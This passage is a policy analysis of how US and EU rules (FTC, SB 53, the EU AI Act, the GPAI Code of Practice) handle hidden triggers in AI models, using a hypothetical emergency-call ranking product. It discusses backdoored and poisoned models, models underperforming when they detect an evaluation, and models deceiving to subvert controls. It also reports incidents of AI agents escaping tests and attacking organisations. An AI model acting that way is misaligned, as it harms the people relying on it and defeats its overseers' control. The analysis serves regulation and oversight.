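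In October 2026, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each, covering security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). A spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas and their consumer protection purpose (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month, the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

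The agency has not announced any findings, but with both marketing materials and internal safety documents, its staff could compare what each company told customers with what it knew at the time. Curi also reports that a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the day the document demands went out, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

California has a more specific rule in SB 53, which forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, also must not mislead people about their compliance with their own safety frameworks. Neither prohibition applies to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances.

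A statement that specified tests found no sign of a hidden objective should usually fit that exception. A flat statement that a model has no hidden objective would be harder to defend as reasonable, because so much published research shows that tests can't establish this. Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalties, which apply only to large frontier developers.

The rule would probably not apply to the call software. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, through specified conduct such as help with biological weapons or a model evading control. A badly ranked queue of emergency calls doesn't obviously fit this definition, even if many people die.

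Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a statement can be misleading even when every fact in it is correct, if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer and affect a purchase. Leaving out important information can also breach the directive. Courts and authorities can require a company to prove its factual claims, and can treat a claim as inaccurate if the proof is missing or inadequate. The directive also bans companies from claiming that a public or private body has approved a product when it hasn't.

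An emergency centre is not a consumer, so the directive would not normally cover the sale of the call software. A separate 2006 directive on misleading advertising protects business buyers and gives courts similar powers to demand proof. A public emergency service might have to argue that it counts as a business buyer.

### When "tested and safe" becomes deceptive

The call company did test its software, so "tested" is true. The legal risk comes from "safe", and from what a buyer will take the two words to mean together. A dispatcher might reasonably conclude that the tests covered the conditions the centre works under, including nights when someone is trying to disrupt it.

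The company could fairly reply that the FTC pursues only reasonable interpretations of an advertisement, and that few buyers think a safe product can never fail. A manager who buys a "safe" ambulance knows that it can crash. If a buyer survey showed that emergency centres understood the phrase as "few errors on ordinary calls", the 10,000 clean calls would be decent support for the claim.

But most of the factors that the FTC weighs count against an unqualified claim. Patients could die if the claim is false, and replaying more recorded calls is affordable. Experts broadly agree that tests can't exclude hidden triggers, so the company has no reasonable basis for the claim if a buyer takes "safe" to mean free of them.

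The phrase would be hard to defend on any reading if the company knew of a trigger it hadn't fixed, or had left an unfavourable test out of its summary, as Evolv allegedly did. The same applies if the tests were run on an earlier version or included no calls in a language the brochure lists. Calling an assessor independent would also mislead if the company chose the tests and could block publication.

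A short replacement would avoid most of these problems: "Version 2 made no dangerous errors on 10,000 calls drawn from three centres. We have not tested it against deliberate attacks." This wording is less attractive in a brochure, and a competitor with weaker evidence may advertise more boldly, so honest companies benefit when the regulator holds everyone to the same standard.

Strict rules on misleading statements can also encourage silence, since a company that publishes nothing about its tests can't misdescribe them. A regulator should combine those rules with a duty to disclose certain facts.

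### Who should receive which information

The public needs enough information to judge a safety claim. A company that builds on a model needs enough to protect its own product, and the regulator needs the full record, including unfavourable results. Vetted evaluators, outside experts whom the regulator has approved and bound to secrecy, need to be able to repeat the tests and add their own. The table shows one way to divide disclosure among these groups for the call software and the model underneath it.

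| Information | Public | Companies building on the model | Regulator | Vetted evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test counts | Number of independent tests, failures and the resulting bound | The same, by language and input format | All results, including abandoned tests | The test inputs and the grading |
| Conditions tried | Version, settings and types of input | Exact settings | Full scripts and search methods | The means to rerun and vary them |
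| Access given | Who tested, who paid, and whether they saw outputs, weights or training records | The same | Contracts and any limits on publication | The access needed to check the claim |
| Known triggers | That one exists, what it does and whether a fix is available | Enough to detect or block it, in confidence | The trigger and all affected versions | A working example |
| Untested areas | A plain list | A detailed list | The list, with reasons | Freedom to test them |

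Most items in the public column, such as the number of tests, the failures and the untested languages, do not show competitors how the company built its model. The case for trade secrecy is stronger for the weights, the training data and the test calls themselves. Publishing the test calls would also make the next test less informative, because developers could train on them and models might learn to recognise them.

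SB 53 has a sensible rule for redactions. A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A regulator could add the right to read that version, because otherwise only the developer knows whether the redactions changed the meaning.

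The Evolv case suggests that the need for secrecy can justify withholding the details of a failure, but rarely the fact that it happened or how often. A scanner company may have a good reason not to publish which knives get through. Publishing that 42% of knives got through is much less useful to an attacker, and a school needs that figure to decide whether to buy the scanner.

A working trigger is the hardest case to disclose because anyone who reads it can use it without technical skill. Barnett and Thiergart make an exception to their publication rule for information that would alert malicious people to new ways of causing harm. Seth and Sankarapu raise a similar concern about inspecting a model's internals, since a method that locates the part responsible for refusing dangerous requests could also help someone disable that part.

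How much protection secrecy gives depends on where the trigger came from. If somebody planted it, that person already knows it, and silence mainly keeps the potential victims uninformed. If it arose by accident, perhaps nobody outside the developer knows it, and publishing it would create new attackers. Since the developer often can't tell which kind it has found, it should first warn the companies that use the model and give them a fixed period to block the trigger. It should then publish the details unless the regulator agrees to a delay.

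The developer of an open-weight model may not know who downloaded it and can't repair copies it doesn't control. A confidential warning to everyone who asks for one would also reach attackers. The regulator could help by keeping a list of high-risk products and the models they use, so that the companies responsible for those products receive the warning even if the developer has never heard of them.

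If a trigger is a fixed string of random characters, the developer could publish a fingerprint of the string instead of the string itself. Companies could then check incoming text for a match without learning the string. This would not work for a district name, because anyone could fingerprint all 500 names and find the match. It would also fail for a theme or a transcript layout, which has no single string to match. In those cases even a general description can reveal the trigger, so the public notice might have to be limited to the harm, the affected versions and what users should do until there is a fix.

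## Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The call company will check its own software against the AI Act's requirements, record why it thinks the software meets them, and sign a declaration before it starts selling. The Act doesn't require an outside assessor to check emergency-call software before it is sold, or most other systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act in July 2026, sets when the requirements apply. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems on the Annex III list, including the call software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts.

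Systems already on sale by then are exempt from the requirements unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A company that sells to a publicly run emergency centre in November 2027 and leaves the design unchanged therefore has more than two and a half years before it must comply, which gives it a reason to keep an old model in service.

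### From classification to the technical file

The company first classifies its software. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The provider here is the call company, not the firm whose weights it downloaded. Annex III covers systems that classify emergency calls. Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that do only narrow procedural or preparatory work, but a ranking that affects who gets help first is hard to fit into that exemption.

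Article 9 requires a risk management system throughout the product's life. The company must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. Published experiments have made hidden triggers a foreseeable risk for anyone who builds on a downloaded model, even though the company cannot foresee a particular trigger phrase.

Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or information. The company can't use this limit to leave triggers that nobody could find out of its risk file, because the separate rule that sends "not breathing" calls straight to a dispatcher reduces the harm from those triggers too.

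Article 9 also requires the company to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" it defined in advance. An assessor should ask for proof of when the company chose its thresholds, because a company that chooses them after seeing the results can always pass.

Article 10 sets quality criteria for training, validation and testing data, including where the data came from and how people labelled it. The criteria clearly cover the calls the company used for fine-tuning, but it is less clear whether they cover the text the original developer used. The Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, and the developer used its text to fit most of the call software's parameters. But the company has never seen that text, so it can't show that the text meets the criteria. Article 10 also deals mainly with errors, gaps and bias, and 250 poisoned documents in a huge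 collection would hardly affect measures of any of these.

Article 11 requires technical documentation, and Annex IV lists its contents. The company must describe any pre-trained third-party components and how it changed them, where its training data came from, its cybersecurity measures, and its tests, with signed and dated reports. This covers much of what an assessor would want to know about triggers. However, the company could truthfully write that it downloaded the model from a public site and knows nothing about the data the model was trained on, and Annex IV doesn't specify whether that answer is enough.

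Small and mid-sized companies may give the same information on a simplified form, which the Commission is to draw up and notified bodies must accept. The form should still have fields for the downloaded file's fingerprint and source, and for any missing training records, since these take little time to fill in.

Articles 12 to 14 also require automatic logs, instructions for use and human oversight. The instructions must describe known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity. A company that has found a trigger and not fixed it must therefore tell the emergency centres about it.

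### Article 15 and the words "where appropriate"

The Act comes closest to mentioning hidden triggers in Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Paragraph 5, as given in the European Commission's online edition (*Article 15*), requires measures, "where appropriate", against attacks on the training data ("data poisoning") and on "pre-trained components" ("model poisoning"). The downloaded model is such a component, so the paragraph covers the call company's main risk.

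Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, argue that "where appropriate" still requires the provider at least to assess what protection each component mentioned in the paragraph needs, including training data, pre-trained parts and inputs. On this reading, the provider can leave out a measure but must be able to explain why. This is more convincing than reading "where appropriate" as leaving the provider free to do nothing about poisoning, because under the paragraph the provider's technical solutions "shall include" these measures, and those words would mean little if the whole list were optional.

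Which measures are appropriate depends on the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Lives depend on the call rankings, and the company didn't see the base model's training, so it would struggle to justify taking no measures against poisoning. It would have a better case for refusing a particular expensive measure, such as a blind audit, if experts don't yet treat it as normal practice.

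Article 15 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and "resilient" to attacks by unauthorised third parties. Nolte and colleagues infer that the standard for errors and faults is stricter, perhaps because providers have more control over their own mistakes than over attackers. A provider that can't tell whether somebody planted a trigger or it arose by accident should apply the stricter standard.

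Evaluation awareness fits neither category well, because a model that ranks calls differently when it recognises a test hasn't been attacked and may have no fault in the usual sense. An assessor could rely instead on the requirement that systems perform "consistently" throughout their lifecycle, but Nolte and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't define consistency or specify how to measure it. They find the same problem with "model flaws", which Article 15(5) lists alongside the attacks, and suggest reading the term as flaws that make an attack possible. On that reading, an accidental trigger would count as a model flaw if an outsider could discover and use it.

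Article 15 also allows providers to achieve robustness through technical redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans. The "not breathing" rule is one such backup.

The 2026 amendment added a shortcut for products that also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU law on the security of digital products. A system that meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of that law counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. One condition is that the product's declaration under that law demonstrates the protection Article 15 requires, so the company must still deal with poisoning.

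### Self-assessment and notified bodies

Article 43 determines who carries out the assessment. Under Annex VI, which the Act calls internal control, the provider checks its quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the requirements, and confirms that it developed the product as documented. Under Annex VII, a notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation.

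| System | Who assesses it before sale | Outsiders' access to data and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency-call ranking and all other Annex III uses except biometrics | The provider, under Annex VI | No right of access |
| Biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition | The provider may choose Annex VI if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications; otherwise a notified body, under Annex VII | A notified body has the rights in points 4.3 to 4.5 of Annex VII |
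| AI in products such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the product's own safety law requires, often a notified body | The same rights, if a notified body takes part |

Until the necessary standards exist, a notified body must assess a system that infers shoppers' moods from their faces, but not one that triages patients in cardiac arrest.

When the company is satisfied with its own assessment, it signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for compliance. It also registers the system in an EU database and adds the CE marking, which can be digital for software. For this software, the marking records only the company's own conclusion, though an emergency centre might take it as proof of an official test. If a notified body took part, its identification number follows the marking. Under product liability law, a family suing after a wrong ranking may rely on evidence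 that the software did not conform.

### What a notified body may see

Annex VII doesn't currently apply to the call software, but it shows how much access the Act can give an outside assessor. *Annex VII*, in the same European Commission online edition, sets out that access in stages.

Where relevant, point 4.3 gives the notified body full access to the training, validation and testing data, but only as far as its tasks require. This access can be remote where appropriate. Point 4.4 lets the body demand more evidence or tests from the provider. If the body is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself.

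Point 4.5 lets the notified body access the trained model and its parameters, including the weights, only if it needs them to assess conformity, has exhausted all other reasonable means and found them insufficient, and gives reasons for its request. Laws on intellectual property and trade secrets still apply.

This sequence works reasonably well for ordinary faults, because a strange test result gives the assessor a reason to look further. A hidden trigger may produce no strange results, even over 10,000 test calls, which would leave the notified body with no failure to cite in its request.

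The notified body's best argument for access to the model under point 4.5 of Annex VII is that a backdoored model can produce the same outputs as a clean one, so further tests aren't a reasonable way to settle the question. The provider can reply that the Act requires an appropriate level of robustness, not proof that no trigger exists, and that tests are enough to show that level. The wording of point 4.5 supports either side.

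If the base model is open-weight, the notified body can download and scan it without anyone's permission. It still needs the provider's permission, or a successful request under point 4.5, to inspect the fine-tuned version. The right to see training data helps less, because the provider can't hand over data that only the base model's developer has.

If the training data doesn't meet the requirements, the notified body must refuse the certificate, and the provider must retrain the system before applying again. The call company can't retrain the base model on different text, so it would probably have to start again with another model.

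### Harmonised standards in late 2026

Most of the Act's requirements are general, and European standards are meant to fill in the details. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing these standards at the European Commission's request. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, submits its reference for publication in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard meets the requirements it covers, unless there is reason to think otherwise. This is called the presumption of conformity.

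The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, one harmonised standard for the Act was available, EN 18286 on quality management, and the rest were still in development. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October 2026 as the date it took effect. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) says the standard supports Article 17, which covers how a provider organises its work. Following it fully would therefore not give the call company a presumption of conformity with the Act's requirements on poisoning.

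The most relevant draft is prEN 18282, a cybersecurity standard from CEN-CENELEC titled *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Public consultation ended on 15 July 2026, according to the German standards body DIN's entry for the draft, *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The draft has separate clauses on data poisoning and model poisoning, and clauses on poisoning-resistance tests and acceptance criteria. Its definition of data poisoning includes data that a system retrieves while running, so it would cover the call software's store of past calls. The list of definitions has no entry for "backdoor".

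The standard's introduction says that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks and that the standard doesn't guarantee protection against every attack. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, a provider can use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. This approach is realistic, but the presumption of conformity could make the standard seem stronger than it is. An emergency centre might learn that its software meets the European standard on model poisoning without learning that the standard offers no guarantee.

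The draft focuses on attacks by unauthorised third parties, so a company could comply with it without looking for accidental triggers. Other drafts may partly cover these. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists standards on risk management and AI trustworthiness as still in development.

If the acceptance criteria require only that a company test for poisoning, the company can satisfy them with a method that never finds anything. The final standard should therefore require companies to report how often their method detects planted triggers in models known to contain them.

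It may be too late to add this to the first edition. Under a temporary fast track, CEN and CENELEC can skip the formal vote and leave comments for the next version if the consultation on a draft has a positive outcome (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). They say the consultation is still open to all national members and stakeholders. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman called for more openness in the process (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

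### Missing records and the open-source exception

The call company needs records that only the original developer can supply, and Article 25 gives it some help in getting them. Under paragraph 4, the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model used in it must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models, so the developer of a general-purpose language model isn't exempt even if it publishes the model under an open licence. The amendment in the Future of Life Institute's text also made breaches of this paragraph punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

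The duty is written for two companies that deal with each other, but the call company downloaded a file from a public site, and the developer may not know the file exists. Paragraph 4 doesn't specify whether publishing a file counts as supplying it to everyone who downloads it, or what the call company should do if the developer ignores its requests. Because the duty falls on both sides, the call company might be in breach if it builds on a model whose developer won't sign an agreement.

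Paragraph 2 is more specific and requires a supplier to provide technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. A trigger that the supplier had found would be a known failure mode. But this paragraph applies when someone turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, and a file of weights is only one component of a system. A supplier can also avoid the duty by clearly specifying that its system must not be made high-risk. Separate duties on providers of general-purpose models may produce some of the missing documents, but an agreement cannot recover records that the developer never kept.

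### New versions and missing numbers

Under Article 44, a notified body's certificate lasts up to four years for Annex III systems and up to five for AI in regulated products. The certificate identifies the system the body examined, and the body must assess any later change that could affect compliance.

The self-assessed call software has no certificate, but the company must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. The Act (Osborne Clarke's copy) defines such a modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

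This definition leaves a gap for routine fine-tuning. If the company's first assessment includes a plan to retrain the model every month on new calls, the company can argue that the monthly retraining is never a substantial modification. Yet a poisoned record or an unusual transcript layout could add a trigger in any month.

A separate security standard from ETSI, another European standards organisation, has a better rule for retraining. AI News reports that it treats a system retrained on new data as a new version that needs fresh security tests. But following it doesn't create a presumption of conformity under the AI Act.

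The other weakness is that the Act sets no numerical threshold for "appropriate". Suppose the company sets its limit at one dangerous error in 1,000 calls. About 3,000 test calls without a dangerous error would support that claim at 95% confidence, but at a million calls a year the software could still make up to 1,000 dangerous errors. A competitor that set its limit at one in 100,000 would need about 300,000 error-free test calls, yet would sign the same kind of declaration.

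A single numerical limit for the whole Act would make little sense, because the Act covers software for sorting job applications as well as software for sorting emergency calls. The Commission could recommend a limit for each use, and Article 15(2) already requires it to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods.

### Proposals for certification and their costs

The Commission could require a notified body to assess emergency-call software without a new act of Parliament. Article 43(6) allows it to extend the Annex VII procedure to other Annex III uses, but it must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. It would also have to extend the new Annex XIV, which lists the types of system notified bodies may be designated to assess and includes only biometric uses from Annex III. The company would pay fees and wait longer to launch. Few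 assessors have experience with hidden triggers, so early certificates might confirm little more than that the documents had been checked.

A conditional certificate, which Annex VII already allows, would make the limits of such an assessment explicit. For the call software, the certificate could cover one fingerprinted version and the transcript formats used in the tests. It could lapse if the company switches off the "not breathing" rule or retrains the model without testing a fresh sample. Emergency centres could put the same conditions in their purchase contracts now.

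The extra work these conditions create is mainly repeated testing. If a grader needs one minute per call, 10,000 calls take about 167 hours, or roughly four working weeks, so a company that retrains every month would need a full-time grader. It might instead retrain less often and leave known faults in place for longer. The conditions should therefore allow urgent repairs after a smaller test, with the full test soon afterwards.

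Another proposal is to require provenance records. The ETSI standard requires developers to record the web address and collection time of public training data. OWASP, a software security non-profit, recommends reproducible training, a chain of custody and fingerprints of approved weights in its guidance *Development-time threats*. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* proposes a standard for signed, auditable model files, though the company sells security products and would benefit from demand for such checks.

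A strict provenance rule would exclude many open-weight models from high-risk uses, including those with no trigger, and small companies would lose a cheap starting point. A more proportionate rule would let a company use a model with missing records if it disclosed the gap and had stronger safeguards that don't depend on the model.

Point 4.5 could also let notified bodies inspect a model's weights from the start, rather than only after exhausting every other method, when the system's provider didn't train the model. The trade-secret objection is weak for a base model that anyone can download, but stronger for the fine-tuned version, which may also have memorised details from real emergency calls. Inspecting the weights on the company's premises would reduce the risk of a leak but would still require scarce specialists.

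Some critics would reject all these additions because they think the Act already demands too much. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems, and that the 2026 amendment bought time and made mostly cosmetic changes. This objection is strongest against expensive checks that provide little evidence, such as a compulsory scan of every high-risk system for triggers that scanners can rarely find.

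The objection applies much less to checking a file's fingerprint, which takes minutes, or to listing the records that are missing. Regulators could require both of every provider that builds on someone else's model, and reserve notified bodies, early access to weights and blind audits for uses such as ranking emergency calls, where one error can kill someone.

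## Duties for frontier models and companies' safety frameworks

The model that the call company downloaded went on the market without a conformity assessment. The AI Act requires that assessment only for high-risk systems, and a general-purpose model is a component that can be built into thousands of products its developer never sees. Developers of the most capable models instead have continuing duties to test their own models, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and report to the European Commission, whose AI Office can then investigate.

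The EU's code of practice for frontier developers requires outside evaluators. This supports the view, which Fortune (2026) attributes to some people, that the EU rules imply a need for independent auditors. Their other argument, that high-risk systems must undergo an external conformity assessment, is weaker because most of these systems need no outside assessor.

### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

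*Article 55* requires the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattacks. The article doesn't mention backdoors or hidden objectives. Until a harmonised standard exists, a developer can use an approved code of practice to demonstrate compliance, or show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way.

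The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) supplies the details in its chapter on safety and security, which the European Commission describes as relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act.

A developer that signs must always assess four risks: loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It must also look for other systemic risks, such as major accidents and threats to critical infrastructure. A trigger that made a model deceive its operators would fall under loss of control. A trigger that misranked emergency calls in one company's product probably wouldn't count as systemic, though it might if most of Europe's emergency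 services used the same model.

For each risk, the developer defines measurable tiers of danger and explains which it will accept. It must base the tiers on what the model can do, and may also consider what the model tends to do. This rule suits misuse, where most of the danger comes from the model's abilities. But a hidden trigger affects what the model tends to do, so a developer could base its tiers on abilities alone, and evidence of conditional misbehaviour would then not change the model's tier.

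The developer must also add a safety margin to allow for tests that failed to bring out everything the model can do, the past accuracy of similar assessments, and safeguards that someone might disable. A developer that saw no sabotage in 10,000 independent trials could therefore use the upper bound of 0.03% in its risk estimate instead of zero. The Code sets no minimum margin, and the developer itself decides whether the result is acceptable.

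### Tests and outside evaluators

The Code's testing rules address evaluation awareness. Its definition of deception includes underperforming when a model detects an evaluation, and developers must use methods that minimise this risk. They must also test models in conditions similar to expected use and run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour.

Testing teams must have adequate access, which can include the model's internal activity, its written reasoning, relevant training data and the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. This is much better access than outside evaluators have usually had, but the developer decides what is adequate unless the Commission intervenes.

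Independent outsiders must also evaluate the model, with the same standard of access. The developer chooses them and explains its choice. It can go without them if an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, finds nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. Separate evaluators get free access after release, and the developer normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

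A developer can skip outside evaluation of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, but this exemption is badly suited to hidden triggers. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the developer must not foresee a materially different way for it to cause harm or know of any difference that would materially increase the risk. A poisoned model could meet all these conditions, because its benchmark scores would look normal and the developer wouldn't know about the poisoning.

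The exemption spares developers from repeating expensive evaluations of minor variants, which is a reasonable aim. The Commission could keep it and still require, for every exempt model, a check of the training data and an unbroken chain of signed checkpoints.

### The report to the AI Office

Before release, the developer sends the AI Office a Model Report, in which it explains in detail why it considers the risks acceptable. It must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. This requirement could be valuable for hidden triggers. For example, a developer that relies on reading its model's reasoning should state that its argument fails if the model learns to plan harm without writing the plan down.

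The report includes all relevant test results, any available reports by outside evaluators, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples show how a test worked but reveal little about rare behaviour. If 1% of the transcripts contained something suspicious, five samples would have about a 5% chance of including one of them. The Code lets the AI Office ask for more samples, and it would need about 300 for a 95% chance.

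The AI Office gets the full report, minus any redactions required by national security law. The public gets at most a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The call company may therefore never see the conditions under which the developer expects its own argument to fail, although the company needs that information more than most readers do.

Developers must update the report when something seriously undermines their reasoning, and at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions. New research showing that a test method misses triggers could require an update even if the model hasn't changed.

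### Insiders and tampering

The Code comes closest to addressing backdoors in its security rules. Developers must protect against insider threats, whether from employees, infiltrators or AI models themselves. They must run background checks on people who could read or change unreleased weights, isolate models so that they can't copy themselves elsewhere, and check training data for signs of tampering. A developer can replace any of these measures with another that achieves the same aim.

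The Code doesn't specify how to check the data for tampering, or what share of tampering planted as a test the check should find. An automated filter that looks for odd strings of characters could count as a check, even though it could miss 250 poisoned documents that look ordinary. The Code's list of measures also leaves out signed checkpoints and two-person approval of changes to training data.

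Another exemption leaves a larger gap. The security rules don't apply to a model if anyone can download the weights of a more capable one. This makes sense for theft, since a thief gains little by stealing a model weaker than a free one, but much less for sabotage, because a backdoor in a weaker model can still hurt the people who rely on it. The call company's base model could easily be exempt if a stronger open-weight model was available while its developer was training it. The Code also mentions reviewing training data for poisoning, but only as an example of a method for analysing risk.

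Someone inside the company has to be responsible for these duties. The Code describes an arrangement in which the executive who monitors risk doesn't also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies the division of responsibilities as the part of the Code's rules on responsibility that most needs clarification, and provides a checklist for it.

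### What the Commission can demand

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *Article 91* lets it demand the documents that the Act requires and any other information it needs to assess compliance. This could include training logs, lists of data sources and records of who changed what, if the developer kept them.

*Article 92*, in the same European Commission edition, lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. The Office can do this to check compliance if the developer's documents are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel. Since Article 55 doesn't require proof that a model has no trigger, a developer could argue that its documents are sufficient and no compliance evaluation is needed. The Commission would have a better case for an evaluation to investigate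 systemic risks, which doesn't depend on gaps in the documents.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how much access the European Commission can request. This can include the weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs, up to the level of access the developer's own employees have. With such access, an expert could repeat experiments like Anthropic's, which suppressed the internal signs that a model had recognised a test. The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

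The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of what the evaluators do. This stops the developer from learning the tests and training the next model to pass them. But the evaluators then need to keep reliable records themselves, since nobody else could later establish what they tried.

When appointing experts, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with developers in at least the previous 12 months. This protects independence but may make recruitment harder, because many experts on frontier models gained their experience by working with the companies that build them.

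The Commission can request safeguards under *Article 93* (European Commission edition) if an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary and appropriate. In urgent cases, the July regulation lets the Commission block a model from the market on preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the rules. Recalling an open-weight model would stop new official downloads, but the call company's copy would keep working.

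These powers are much stronger than those of a notified body, which must exhaust all other reasonable means before it can access a model's weights. They are also discretionary, so the Commission might never evaluate a particular frontier model, whereas a notified body examines every system submitted to it.

The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets companies that build on another firm's model, such as the call company, report suspected breaches of Articles 53 to 55 of the EU AI Act, with reasons and, where possible, evidence. Complaints aren't anonymous. Article 53 requires developers to give information to companies that build on their models, but it exempts most models released under a free and open-source licence unless they pose systemic risk. If the call company's base model is exempt, its developer may not have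 to answer some of the company's questions.

### Harm during testing

The Act's duties may not cover the whole period before a model's release. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing.

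Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers think the Act's research exemption puts testing outside its scope. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. On a strict reading, Article 55 therefore doesn't apply to an unreleased model, however much damage it does.

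However, Article 55 covers risks that may stem from a model's "development", and that word would have little effect if the duties began only at release. People familiar with the inquiries told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission's case would be strongest for a model that was already on sale when the developer tested it, because the exemption covers only the period before release.

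The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October, after the AI Office judged their voluntary documents insufficient. It was still assessing the replies in early December, and formal proceedings could open that month or in January. A developer found to have broken the rules could be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales.

The dispute affects any regulator that wants more aggressive searches for hidden triggers. A search succeeds when it makes the model misbehave, so the test environment has to contain that misbehaviour. A regulator that demands better tests should also demand proof that the environment is secure.

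### Rules in the United States

California's SB 53, which relies on disclosure rather than outside audits, is clearer than EU law about unreleased models. Large frontier developers must address catastrophic risks from using models inside the company and send summaries of their assessments of these risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

SB 53 also requires developers to report when a model uses deceptive techniques to subvert their controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. This exception makes sense because developers would otherwise have a reason not to run such tests. But developers can report deception only after someone has noticed it, and a hidden trigger may leave them nothing to report.

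Seth and Sankarapu note that the earlier SB 1047 would also have required a way to shut models down, a provision that SB 53 dropped. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar to SB 53. From January 2027, it requires large developers to publish their safety protocols, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them.

*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that called for a voluntary framework giving the federal government access to top models up to 30 days before release. That is roughly as long as the EU Code suggests for an evaluation. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the government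 looks for hidden triggers, and a company shouldn't cite government access as evidence that the government found none.

Congress has considered a more formal system in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill from Representative Jay Obernolte. It would have the federal government oversee how companies develop and deploy frontier AI. The bill's full title includes the words "Independent Evaluation".

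| Rules | Most relevant requirement for hidden triggers | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Article 55 | State-of-the-art evaluation, including adversarial testing | The Commission, if it chooses to investigate |
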